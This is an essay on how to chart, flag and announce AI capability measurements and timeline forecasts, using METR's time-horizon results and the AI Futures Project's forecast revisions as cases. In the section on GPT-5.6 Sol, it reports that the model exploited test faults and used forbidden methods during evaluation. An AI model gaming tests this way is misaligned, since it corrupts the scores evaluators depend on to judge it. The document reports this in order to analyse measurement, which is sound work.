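Economists disagree about whether to score a forecast against the first published figure or a later one. People reacted to the first figure, but the later one is usually closer to the truth. For AI forecasts, a reasonable compromise is to score against corrected figures but not re-estimated ones. Someone who forecast a value on Time Horizon 1.1 was predicting the result METR would get from that suite if it calculated properly, so the March fix should apply. A re-estimate based on new tasks should not, because the forecast wasn't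 about tasks METR had yet to choose.

A forecast can't be scored on the task suite it named if that suite can no longer measure the answer. Ajeya Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, well above the 16 hours at which Time Horizon 1.1 becomes unreliable. On the November suite, GPT-6 Astra reportedly reached about a work week, close to her 80th percentile of 40 hours. By that figure, her median was too low, but the change of tasks might explain some of the miss. A question writer can prepare by stating in advance what happens if the publisher replaces the suite. The new suite would settle the question only after models had been measured on both suites to show how far the values shift, and otherwise the question would be void.

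## How should a chart show a value that is unreliable or missing?

By the spring of 2026, the best models were nearly too strong for METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite, and some of the newest estimates were much less informative than the older ones. A chart still shows each estimate as the same kind of dot, even if its interval is very wide, the model is too strong for the test, or one scoring decision changes the result severalfold. A model that METR never measured has no dot, so readers may not know it exists.

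### Wide intervals

Readers of METR's chart could easily miss how uncertain some of the estimates were. Lee found Claude Opus 4.6's interval of 5 to 66 hours by hovering over its dot, which is impossible in a screenshot. The April 2026 forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* criticized the chart for cutting off the upper end of the model's error bar, where the estimate was least certain.

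The same post explains why a test with 228 tasks can leave so much uncertainty. Opus 4.6 succeeded in 98% of its attempts at the 82 tasks that take a person less than four minutes, so those tasks are almost no help in estimating its limit.

The post also argued that METR's test fails to separate models that obviously differ, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because their intervals overlap. LawrenceC, who works at METR, replied that the intervals mostly reflect uncertainty about the choice of tasks, and that differences between models are generally significant. Suppose METR redraws its sample of tasks three times. Model A's horizon comes out at 2, 4 and 8 hours, and model B's at 3, 6 and 12. The ranges overlap heavily, but B's horizon is 1.5 times A's in every draw, because an easier set of tasks raises both. A publisher who wants readers to compare models should therefore print an interval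 for the ratio of their horizons. LawrenceC thought the real fix was probably a better way to present the uncertainty.

### Beyond the test's range

On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, with a 50% time horizon of "at least 16 hours" and an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The same day, METR put a notice on the chart: "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite." Only 5 of the 228 tasks are that long, so solving three of them instead of two moves a model's success rate on them from 40% to 60%, across the 50% threshold.

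METR's interval for Mythos's time horizon starts at 8.5 hours, even though "at least 16 hours" reads like a lower bound. The test stops working well at 16 hours, and the results are consistent with a true horizon of nine or ten. Someone who needs a value that Mythos very probably exceeds should use 8.5 hours.

The interval also doesn't show that the Mythos measurement is less reliable than others. Its upper bound is 6.5 times its lower bound, compared with about 13 times for Opus 4.6, so a reader judging by the error bars would trust the Mythos value more. But the interval comes from resampling the existing tasks, which can't show how a model would do on longer tasks that the suite lacks.

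METR's notice covers dots above 16 hours, which leaves out Opus 4.6 at 12 hours. But most of that model's interval lies above 16 hours, and LawrenceC described its real horizon as beyond what the suite could accurately measure. A better rule would flag any model whose interval extends past 16 hours. Opus 4.6 would then be flagged, but not Claude Opus 4.5, whose interval ends at about 12 hours.

People also drop the "at least" when they repeat the number. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, from Faster, Please!, kept METR's warning about noise but said that Mythos had completed some tasks that take skilled humans "roughly 16 hours". A reader would think the true value is about as likely to be below 16 hours as above it.

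METR could have led with Mythos's 80% horizon, which a chart in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts at about four hours, a length at which the suite has more tasks. This is only a partial solution, because METR's fitted curve makes the 80% horizon depend on results on the longest tasks, but it would keep the main figure within the test's range for a few more doublings.

Longer tasks extend the range, but they are slow to build. LawrenceC mentioned a set, made by METR and Epoch AI, that models had partly saturated while it was still in development. "Our current task suite" in the May notice became ambiguous when METR released a new suite in November. A notice should name the suite it covers, and each new suite needs its own stated limit.

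### A lower bound in a trend line

Anyone who fits a trend has to decide what to do with a value like "at least 16 hours". Treating it as exactly 16 hours makes progress look slower than it is. Suppose six models come out four months apart, with true horizons of 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 hours. The test can't measure above 16 hours, so the publisher records the last two as "at least 16".

| Models in the fit | Doubling time from the fitted line |
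|---|---|
| All six, with true values | 4 months |
| The first five, with the fifth entered as 16 hours | 5 months |
| All six, with the last two entered as 16 hours | 6.4 months |

The apparent slowdown comes entirely from the test, and it gets worse with every model that passes the limit.

Leaving out the last two models would give the right answer here, but only because the example has no noise. Suppose two models both have a true horizon of 16 hours, but measurement noise puts one at 12 hours and the other at 21. A publisher who drops every value above 16 hours keeps only the 12, so the trend again comes out too low.

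When a value is known only to exceed a bound, statisticians can use censored regression, which assumes only that the true value is above the bound. Suppose the bound is 16 hours and models scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of half a doubling. If a trend line passes through 32 hours on the model's release date, the chance of a value above 16 is 98%, so the regression barely penalizes that line. It heavily penalizes a line through 8 hours, which gives only a 2% chance. An ordinary fit that treats the value as exactly 16 would penalize both lines equally, because each misses by one doubling.

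The method works only if the bound doesn't exclude plausible values. For Mythos, that means setting the bound at 8.5 hours, because a hard bound at 16 would rule out values within METR's interval. Fitting the trend directly to every model's results on individual tasks would be better still, because the analyst wouldn't have to reduce Mythos to a single number.

### Three values for one model

In June 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, shortly before its release. In some runs the model exploited faults in the test or used methods that the task's rules forbade, and METR detected this more often than with any public model it had tested using the same software. The time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored those runs:

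| Treatment of rule-breaking runs | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

Each treatment rests on a guess about what the model would have done if it had followed the rules. Counting the runs as failures assumes it would have failed every time, and counting them as successes assumes it would always have succeeded. Even leaving them out assumes the model would have done as well on those tasks as on others of the same length. Leaving them out also left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work.

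METR said that none of the three numbers was a robust measurement, but that other test scores OpenAI had shared, together with the long-term trend, suggested Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. That judgment is more useful than any of the three numbers, and a chart can present it only in words.

Plotting only one of the values for Sol would have changed the trend. Lee's April article gives horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Opus 4.6, and implies about 6 hours for GPT-5.2. A line through these five models has a doubling time of 4.8 months. Adding Sol changes the doubling time to 4.9 months if its horizon is 11.3 hours, 4.2 months if it is 71 hours, and 3.8 months if it is 270 hours. The choice of how to score Sol therefore changes the doubling time of a three-year trend by about a month, several times the effect of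 METR's calculation error in March.

Two news reports avoided leading with a single value. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reported the failed measurement in its headline. It gave the lowest and highest values and described the middle one only as unusably uncertain. But it also ranked the 11.3-hour value as roughly level with Opus 4.6 and below Mythos, a comparison that METR's warning rules out. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) gave all three values and added that the test did not show that Sol could reliably do 270 hours of human work. It printed an interval only for the lowest value, so readers couldn't see that the 71-hour value was close to meaningless.

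A report that led with 11.3 hours alone would have made OpenAI's newest model look weaker than Mythos, while one that led with 270 hours would have made it look far stronger than every other model.

### Models with no value

On 2 September, METR's page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without time-horizon estimates. METR tells readers not to treat the chart as a complete record of the most capable models. It has limited capacity and tends to prioritize evaluations used to assess the risks of AI acting autonomously. Its policy is to publish an estimate once the model is public and METR can stand behind the number.

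GPT-5.6 Sol was not on that list, and its three values appeared only in METR's separate post. Someone who read only the chart page would not have learned that METR had tried and failed to measure the model.

Random gaps have little effect on the long-run trend. Removing any one of the four later models from the series in Lee's article gives a doubling time between 4.8 and 5.2 months.

The recent gaps are probably not random, however. A publisher that prints only numbers it considers reliable will tend to leave out models that exceed the test's range or often break its rules, and these may well be the strongest. Nguyen and Fithian wrote in October that METR's plot had ended with Mythos in May. The November update came more than six months after that entry. If horizons were doubling every four months, they roughly tripled in that time, while the chart showed no new points. METR could test for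 this bias by comparing the measured and unmeasured models on an index that covers both, such as Epoch AI's.

Some models without a time horizon have other evaluation results. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 in September, with ten business days of access, on five tasks, including a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model quickly. Such results don't fit on an axis marked in hours, but the chart could mark the model's release date and link to them there.

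If the publisher leaves a value blank, other people fill in their own estimates. Todd used a capability index to estimate 30 to 40 hours for the strongest models. The forum post about METR's error bars included an estimate for Mythos before METR had published one, and stated in capital letters that the estimate was not an actual score.

Climate science offers a good precedent for keeping measured and estimated values apart. Nguyen and Fithian mention a comparison between METR's plot and the Keeling Curve, the record of carbon dioxide in the air over Hawaii since 1958. That record has missing months. The US agency NOAA publishes a version of it, and for years its monthly data file had one column for measured averages, with a code for each missing month, and a separate column in which NOAA filled those months by interpolation.

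### Flags and suppression in official statistics

Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, attaches letters to individual figures. A "u" means low reliability, "e" means estimated, "p" means provisional and "b" marks a break in the series. A colon means no value is available. In its labour force survey, Eurostat uses two limits for each country. It withholds figures below the lower limit, which are based on very small samples, and publishes those between the two limits with a "u". The letters are included in the data as well as the printed tables, so anyone who downloads the figures gets them too.

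METR's series would need nearly all of these marks. Opus 4.6 and Mythos would each get a "u", GPT-5.5 would get a colon, and Sol would get a colon with a "u" to show that METR withheld the number because it was unreliable. A "b" would mark the change of suite in January.

The US National Center for Health Statistics relies more on withholding unreliable figures. Its 2017 standards for percentages require a sample of at least 30 people and an effective sample size, adjusted for people in the same area resembling one another, of at least 30. The center withholds any percentage whose 95% interval is 30 or more points wide and accepts those whose interval is no more than 5 points wide. In between, it withholds a percentage if the interval is wider than 130% of the percentage. For example, it would withhold an estimate of 10% with an interval from 4% to 19%.

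METR's five longest tasks would probably fail the sample rule. Six attempts at each make 30 attempts, which is just enough if each attempt counts separately. But models often pass or fail the same task every time, so the 30 attempts provide far less information than 30 separate tasks would.

The 130% rule would be too strict for time horizons. The interval for Opus 4.5 on the January suite, 170 to 729 minutes, is 175% as wide as the estimate of 320 minutes, so the rule would remove even that model. Dividing the top of the interval by the bottom suits a logarithmic scale better, but no single cutoff gives sensible results. A maximum ratio of ten would exclude the estimate for Opus 4.6, which METR stands behind, but allow the 11.3-hour estimate for Sol, which METR doesn't stand behind. METR needs to record its own judgment of each value, because the width of an interval can't replace that judgment.

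Withholding unreliable values is also a bigger loss on a chart of AI models than in a table of health statistics. A health agency can drop one small group and still describe the population, but the least reliable values on METR's chart belong to the newest models, which most readers came to see.

### How people read error bars, shading and gaps

Even researchers misread error bars. In *Researchers Misunderstand Confidence Intervals and Standard Error Bars*, Belia, Fidler and colleagues (2005) asked journal authors to place two averages so that the difference was just statistically significant. Many of the 473 who responded placed them so that the bars just touched. But when the difference between two separate groups is just significant, their 95% intervals can overlap by about a quarter of their length. Many respondents also ignored whether the two averages came from the same participants,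 which changes the answer. The same mistake is easy to make on METR's chart, where every model attempts the same tasks.

Shading an error bar can help by removing its hard edge. *Error Bars Considered Harmful* (Correll and Gleicher, 2014) found that people looking at a bar chart with error bars judged values inside the bar as likelier than values the same distance above its top. Displays that faded or tapered evenly in both directions avoided this bias. METR's charts avoid it too because they use dots, but a fading error bar would also discourage readers from treating 66 hours as possible and 67 as impossible.

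For comparing models, animation may work better than error bars or violin plots. In *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Outperform Error Bars and Violin Plots*, Hullman, Resnick and Adar (2015) found that people judged how reliably one quantity exceeded another more accurately when they saw a sequence of frames, each showing one possible set of results. METR already produces such sets when it resamples its tasks. Each frame could show every model's time horizon for one sample, and viewers would see the dots rise and fall together while mostly keeping their order. But animation doesn't work in a printed report, and most people see the chart as a still image.

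Song and Szafir (2019), in *Where's My Data?*, compared ways of drawing missing values in line and bar charts. People rated the quality of the data higher when the chart filled the gaps with highlighted estimates than when it left breaks. A publisher who honestly leaves a gap may therefore lose some trust, and filling it may lead readers to trust the data more than the estimates deserve.

These experiments mostly used simple charts and invented data. They don't settle whether a newspaper reader would understand a hollow dot or an arrow without help, so an unusual mark should have a short explanation next to it.

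### A mark for each situation

The scheme below uses METR's models as examples. All of its labels belong on the image itself, because hover text disappears when someone copies the chart.

| Situation | Mark | Label | In the trend fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide interval (Opus 4.6) | Solid dot with a fading bar, drawn to its full length | "12 h (5 to 66)" | Include, with less weight than a precise value |
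| Beyond the test's range (Mythos Preview) | Arrow upward from a line at the 16-hour limit, with a thin bar down to 8.5 | "Off the scale; probably above 8.5 h" | Enter as a lower bound of 8.5 hours |
| Depends on scoring (GPT-5.6 Sol) | Three hollow marks joined by a dotted line, with an arrow on the highest | "11, 71 or over 270 h, depending on how rule-breaking counts" | Leave out of the main fit and publish the result with each value |
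| Not measured (GPT-5.5) | Tick on the date axis at the model's release | "Not measured", with the reason | Leave out and state how many models are missing |

Opus 4.6 would also get the "u" flag, because its interval crosses the 16-hour limit. A value converted from another index should have a different marker shape from the measured values, and no line should connect it to them.

The downloadable data need a column with the same flags as the chart and another giving the reason for each. People redraw METR's chart from these data, and their versions will lack any flag that appears only in METR's image.

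## How should a forecaster announce a changed forecast?

A forecaster who changes a predicted date needs to explain which event the date refers to, whether it is a median or a most likely date, and why it changed. The AI Futures Project has changed its dates several times since it published *AI 2027* in April 2025, and several newspapers misreported one of the changes.

### What the year in the title meant

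Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, and his team began drafting the scenario in early 2024. His median forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the team takes to mean AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, was then 2027. By publication it had moved to 2028. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview, Lifland said basically all the team members still saw 2027 as one of the most likely years, or close to it. They had considered setting the story about a year later, but that would have taken a lot of rewriting, and they didn't think it would change the story's implications.

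The group disclosed the later median in the first footnote on the website, and Kokotajlo mentioned it on social media and to a journalist. Scott Alexander, who rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging, subtitled his launch post on Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027*, "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". The group has also said it was never confident AGI would arrive in 2027. But almost a million people visited the website in the first weeks, and many more must have seen only the title. Kokotajlo later wrote that he hadn't expected people to make such a big deal of the difference between mode and median.

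### The faults in the first model

The scenario came with a model that predicted when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that could do an AI researcher's coding far faster and more cheaply than a person. One of its two methods started from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and extended it to the length the forecaster thought sufficient, which was 10 years for Lifland and a month and a half for his co-author Nikola Jurkovic. The first doubling of the horizon took 4.5 months. In one version, given roughly 40% of the probability, each later doubling took 10% less time than the one before.

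In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym published a critique almost as long as the model's own write-up. The most serious objection was to that 10%. The doubling times are 4.5 months, 4.05, 3.65 and so on, and however many of them one adds, the total never exceeds 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months. The time horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, even if it starts at a nanosecond. It also hardly matters what length of task the forecaster thinks is sufficient, as a calculation with 167 working hours to the month shows:

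| Time horizon required | Doublings needed | Time needed if every doubling takes 4.5 months | Time needed if each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |

Jurkovic and Lifland disagreed about the requirement by a factor of 80, which amounted to a difference of eight months on the curve. These figures leave out the model's other adjustments, such as the one for AI's help with AI research.

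The authors had not explained why they chose 10%, and their simulations included no uncertainty about that figure or about the starting horizon of 15 minutes, even though METR's error bars for the horizon were wide. The method's "exponential" version grew faster than exponentially once the model added AI's help with research. One of the arguments for accelerating growth counted against it, because the authors noted that companies now release models sooner after training them, which makes progress look faster than it is in a series dated by release. A graph the authors had shared on Twitter also didn't match the model's typical path to a superhuman coder in 2027.

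Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. He apologized for the graph, dropped the argument about release dates, agreed that parts of the write-up were unclear, and awarded the physicist $500 under the group's bounty program for finding mistakes. He kept the main conclusion, that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. He first wrote that the critique would not move the group's median significantly, but later edited the reply to say that it plausibly would.

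That July, his own median for AGI moved two years further out. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) attributes the move to "corrections to our timelines model and downlift", without saying how much came from each. "Downlift" presumably means METR's finding that AI tools had slowed developers down.

Lifland also apologized for updating the model without announcing it. The group had put a revised version on its website on 8 June, and for a while no notice there explained the change. The original version's two methods had given medians of 2027 and 2028 for the arrival of a superhuman coder. The revised version gave 2029 and 2030, though it still gave a roughly 25 to 40% chance of one by the end of 2027.

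### Was the model fit to publish?

Lifland defended publishing the model despite its flaws. He thought that it was the least bad model of its kind and that publishing it let other people see the reasoning, criticize it and build something better. The critique supports his second reason, since the physicist found several of the faults by reading the public code.

One commenter on the exchange objected that if the authors choose a curve and its parameters because the results feel right, readers learn what some well-informed people with a good record believe. That is worth knowing, but it is weaker evidence than an extrapolation the authors haven't tuned, and the graphs made their beliefs look like such an extrapolation. Another commenter thought the model had only ever been a check that the story didn't contradict reasonable assumptions. Kokotajlo said this understated the model's role, because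 a crude early version had helped set the date in the story and the later version had helped move his median to 2028.

Lifland agreed that the write-up lacked a prominent statement of how much it relied on judgment. He hesitated to add a disclaimer because general readers might then dismiss the model as useless, though he admitted that this could be motivated reasoning. This worry is the weakest part of his defense, because people in the experiments lost little trust when a publisher admitted uncertainty.

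His own median for a superhuman coder was 2030, later than the model's December 2028, because he had allowed for unknown mistakes, as he explains in Lifland and colleagues' August 2026 update. The group published such adjusted forecasts next to the model's, but with little explanation. Publishing the model was reasonable, but a sentence under the main graph should have said that one of the model's authors had added at least a year to allow for undiscovered errors.

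### How newspapers reported a delay

In December, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) introduced a new model to replace an earlier one. The new model predicted full automation of coding about three to five years later, in large part because its estimate of how much AI would help before that point was lower.

News outlets reported that doomsday had been put off. Qubit's *Nem fejlődik elég gyorsan az AI, halasztani kell a világvégét* (2026; roughly, "AI isn't developing fast enough, the end of the world must be postponed") said that AI would be able to improve itself in the early 2030s "at the earliest", which turned a central estimate into a minimum. In Romania, Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* relayed a story from The Guardian. It kept the important qualification that 2027 had been a "most likely" date and that other team members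 expected later ones, and it quoted Kokotajlo saying that the group's forecasts were already later than 2027 when the scenario came out. But it still compared the old 2027 date with the early 2030s for coding and 2034 for superintelligence.

According to the AI Futures Project, The Guardian, The Independent, The Washington Post and the Daily Mirror compared the mode of an old forecast with the new model's output at median parameters. They also presented that output as Kokotajlo's view, but the model's website was showing results for Lifland's parameters, which gave later dates than Kokotajlo's.

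The forecasters had pushed back their forecasts, but by less than these comparisons suggested. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, and Lifland's moved from 2031 to the start of 2035.

### Four dates from one forecast

An output "at median parameters" is easy to mistake for a median. A model like this one has many uncertain inputs, such as the current doubling time. To get a median date, the forecasters run it thousands of times with randomly drawn inputs and find the date by which half of the runs have reached the milestone. The output at median parameters comes from a single run with every input set to its own median.

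In an invented example, two stages of research remain at the start of 2025 before a milestone is reached. Each stage has a 38% chance of taking one year, a 32% chance of taking two and a 30% chance of taking five, and their lengths are independent.

| Total time | Chance | Chance that the milestone has arrived |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 14% | 14% |
| 3 years | 24% | 39% |
| 4 years | 10% | 49% |
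| 6 years | 23% | 72% |
| 7 years | 19% | 91% |
| 10 years | 9% | 100% |

The most likely total is three years, so the mode is 2028. The median length of each stage is two years, so the output at median parameters is four years, or 2029. But the chance that the milestone has arrived doesn't pass 50% until the sixth year, so the median is 2031. The run at median parameters doesn't include a five-year stage, although there is about an even chance that at least one stage will take that long.

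A story that gives each stage its most likely length, one year, reaches the milestone even earlier, in 2027, a year before the mode. Lifland told AXRP that the team didn't want to just write down the most likely thing at each point, though his worry was that the story would contain too few surprising events.

### The repairs of January 2026

The group's clarification named the articles and listed their errors. It also tabulated the forecasts for each milestone, with separate columns for the mode, the median and the output at median parameters. Separate rows showed the models' outputs and Kokotajlo and Lifland's own forecasts after adjusting for the models' limitations.

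The group also added a paragraph to the foreword on the *AI 2027* website explaining that the authors had never been confident about the year. It made the model's website open with Kokotajlo's parameters, because journalists had assumed that the site showed his view. The old site had correctly stated in its top left corner whose parameters it was using, but evidently few reporters had noticed or understood this.

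The clarification also described the comparison as "tricky since we didn't report our new mode or old medians very prominently". A journalist writing in December needed an old and a new value of the same kind, but the most visible old date was the one in the scenario's title. The "3-5 years" near the top of the December announcement made this worse because it compared one model with another rather than showing how far anyone's beliefs had moved.

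The December announcement now links to the clarification, and the clarification links to the forecasts that replaced it in April. The group has also corrected some of its pages in place. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that progress on the measurable ones was roughly 65% of the predicted pace. In July they added a dated, one-sentence note under that figure saying that newer data put it closer to 75%, and they left the 65% visible. The note is much better than the silent change of June 2025.

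### Should the title change?

A reader urged the group to rename the scenario, perhaps to "If AI was 2027". The reader argued that people who remember only the title will think the authors are changing their predictions after the fact, even if they have been saying "2028" all along. The reader advised the group to decide which two to five words it wants people to remember, and to announce the change loudly. The reader accepted that some people would treat this as an admission that the forecast had failed, but thought it would gain the group credibility in the long run.

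Kokotajlo shared the worry but thought renaming had serious downsides as a way to draw attention to something the group had said from the beginning. He preferred to publish more scenarios, including one set around Lifland's later median, because it would be too difficult to keep changing one scenario to match the authors' current views. He added that they might just have to do it.

The better argument for keeping the title is that people can check a dated scenario only if its dates don't change. Lifland and Kokotajlo could say that events were moving at 65% or 75% of the predicted pace because the prediction had stayed the same. If in the summer of 2025 they had moved the story to 2028, the same events would have looked closer to schedule. Kokotajlo's median for AGI also moved to about 2030 and then most of the way back, so a title that followed it would have changed several times in 18 months.

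Both arguments allow for adding context to the title. The group could keep the name and text and put a dated line directly under the title, such as "Published April 2025, when the lead author's median was 2028", followed by the current median. A foreword would be less useful because many people see the title only in a screenshot or search result. For new work, the simplest solution is to keep years out of titles unless the year is the median. The group's 2026 scenario is called *AI 2040: Plan A*, so the group may have to explain again what the year in a title means.

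### What a notice needs

The mistakes over *AI 2027* suggest most of what a notice should contain. It should give the old and new dates in the same sentence, for the same person, event and statistic. If the forecaster has changed the event or statistic, the notice should also give the old forecast in the new terms. It should state any assumption that affects the date, such as whether governments or companies might deliberately slow AI development.

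The announcement should say how much of the change came from fixing errors and how much from new evidence. A forecaster who uses a model can work this out by fixing the errors, running the corrected model on the old data, and then adding the new data. Suppose the old date was 2028, the corrected model gives 2030 on the old data, and adding the new data gives 2029. A notice that said only "2028 to 2029" would suggest that progress had been a little slower than expected, when the new evidence moved the date a year earlier.

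When a forecast changes for more than one reason, the share attributed to each can depend on the order in which the changes are applied. In April 2026, for example, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and cut the 80% horizon he thought necessary for automated coding from three years to one. Under plain exponential growth from Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, the two changes together bring the date forward by about 25 months. The lower requirement accounts for nine of those months if it is applied first and six if it is applied second. The group's real model is more complicated, and his median moved by about a year and a half. A notice could give the lower requirement's share as a range, "a quarter to a third", without misleading readers.

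Many forecasts include a personal adjustment that no one can rerun. Even then, a rough estimate, such as "about half of this change is due to the bug", is much more useful than a list of reasons.

### The updates of April, August and November 2026

The group published three updates to its forecasts in 2026, which did better on some of these points than on others:

| | April | August | November |
|---|---|---|---|
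| Main event | Automated Coder | Automated Coder | Superhuman AI Researcher |
| Statistic | Median | Median, with 10th and 90th percentiles | "Likely" in 2027 |
| Old value | Beside the new one | In a separate chart | Given at the start for Kokotajlo |
| Deliberate slowdown | Not mentioned | Assumed not to happen | Assumed not to happen |
| Reasons for the change | Listed, without shares | Described, without shares | Largest one named, without shares |

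The April update was the clearest. Kokotajlo and colleagues gave both forecasters' old and new medians in a single sentence. Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They defined an Automated Coder as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026), a post on a small website, repeated all four dates and the word "median" correctly. One post is weak evidence, but its writer only had to copy a sentence, while the reporters in January had to put the comparison together themselves.

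Lifland and colleagues opened their August update by saying that their timelines "haven't changed much (they got slightly shorter)". Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder had moved about seven months earlier since April, to November 2027. "Slightly" fairly describes that change in the date but understates the change in his expected wait, which fell from about 27 months in April to about 15 in August. Lifland's median was January 2030, and the update also gave his 90th percentile, October 2070, which showed readers how unsure he was.

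The same update contained another date for Kokotajlo, May 2028, which a hurried journalist could mistake for his median forecast. His actual median was half a year earlier. The May 2028 date comes from a simplified model of how many times faster AI makes software engineers, which assumes that the excess of this speedup over 1 grows exponentially. At his median parameters, the speedup is 2 today, the excess doubles every five months, and an Automated Coder arrives when the speedup reaches 20. The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which is 4.2 doublings and takes 21 months.

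A more important change was in the appendix. Lifland and colleagues wrote that they had not been very clear about whether their forecasts allowed for deliberate slowdowns. Their supplementary materials had implied that they did, but some of the forecasters had assumed the opposite. From August on, every forecast would assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. This was the right thing to clarify, but the April and August dates may not describe quite the same event. Leaving out slowdowns can only make a date earlier, so the new definition might explain part of the shift to "slightly shorter", though the appendix doesn't address this.

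The November update changed the event being forecast. Its title, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", sounds more certain than its text. Lifland and colleagues call a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 only "likely", and they put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65%. "After all" also suggests that the group had returned to a firm prediction, the misunderstanding it had tried to correct in January.

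Switching to a different event could hide how far a forecast had moved. In August, Kokotajlo's most visible date was November 2027, and in November it was again 2027, so someone who compared the two would have concluded that his forecast had not changed. But the first date was for an Automated Coder and the second was for a Superhuman AI Researcher, a harder milestone that he had previously given only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The update did state this old estimate near the top, so a careful reader could see the change. Lifland's old median circulated in a separate statement.

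The update came close to separating the effect of new evidence from the effect of fixing errors in the model. It kept the existing model and its parameter ranges, and selected the simulated runs in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7 in November 2026, a figure it derived from METR's report. The median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher in those runs was February 2027, which shows how METR's evidence changes the forecast with no repairs to the model. This result is fragile because even with Kokotajlo's parameters, fewer than 4% of the runs had reached that speedup, so the date comes from the model's least typical runs. The date moved later when the runs also had to show a speedup of 1.2 times in May.

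They then looked for faults in the model, and said that this analysis was highly preliminary and led to no strong conclusions. A short notice could have said the same:

> Eli Lifland's median for a Superhuman AI Researcher is now 2027, down from about 2030. Both dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. The largest reason for the change is METR's report on Anthropic. We don't yet know how much of the change comes from faults in our August model.

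Such a notice would also help people who disagree. *Quickly, There’s No Time* puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at under 50%, and *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that data from real work contradict the group's recent updates. The notice would show anyone who shares those doubts that the new date depends heavily on one report, and they could then move the date most of the way back towards 2030 without studying the model.

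## When does a run of revisions show that a forecaster is at fault?

A forecaster can move a date later four years in a row, or move it both earlier and later, without having made a mistake. But readers judge forecasters by all their changes together, while a notice explains only one, so the first pattern looks evasive and the second looks confused.

### What a coherent forecaster cannot expect

A forecaster is coherent if their probabilities are consistent with one another. The probability a coherent forecaster gives today for a fixed event, such as an Automated Coder arriving by the end of 2030, equals the expected value of the probability they will give it tomorrow. If they expected to be more confident tomorrow, they would already have a reason to be more confident now.

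To derive this, suppose tomorrow's news can take several forms. Form 1 has a chance q₁ and would lead the forecaster to a probability p₁, form 2 has a chance q₂ and would lead to p₂, and so on. Then:

expected probability tomorrow = q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + …

= P(news 1 and the event) + P(news 2 and the event) + … = P(the event) = probability today

Nobody should be able to predict which way a forecaster's probability will move on average. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. Revisions can still be large, and a fall can even be much more likely than a rise, as long as the rarer rise is bigger.

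### Why an honest date slips

Suppose an event has the same chance of happening every year, and the median date for it is five years away. The yearly chance must then be about 13%, because an 87% chance each year that the event doesn't happen leaves about a 50% chance that it hasn't happened after five years.

| Years passed without the event | Chance of getting this far without it | Chance of meeting the original date | Median, in years from the start |
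|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 5 |
| 1 | 87% | 43% | 6 |
| 2 | 76% | 34% | 7 |
| 3 | 66% | 24% | 8 |
| 4 | 57% | 13% | 9 |
| 5 | 50% | 0% | 10 |

If the first year passes without the event, the median moves a year later and the chance that the event happens by the original date falls from 50% to about 43%. The 13% chance that the event would happen in that first year balances the fall, since 13% plus 87% of 43% is about 50%. This forecaster has an even chance of pushing the date back every year for five years without making any mistake.

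The martingale rule doesn't apply to the median, but one can calculate how far the median should move just because time has passed without the event. If a forecaster gave a 10% chance that the event would have happened by now, and it hasn't, the new median is the date by which the old forecast gave it a 55% chance, because that date splits the remaining 90% in half. For example, Lifland and colleagues reported in August that Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2027 and a 50% chance by November 2027. If January 2027 arrives without one, that alone should move his median by only a month or two, so a slip of a year would need some other explanation.

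### Signs of fault

In *Forecasting Efficiency* (1987), the economist William Nordhaus proposed a test for repeated forecasts of the same thing, such as next year's growth. Forecasters are absorbing news too slowly if their upward revisions tend to be followed by more upward revisions, and overreacting if they tend to be followed by downward ones. When forecasters are too slow, anyone could improve the forecast by moving it further in the direction of the last revision. Nordhaus mostly found slow absorption in the professional forecasts he examined.

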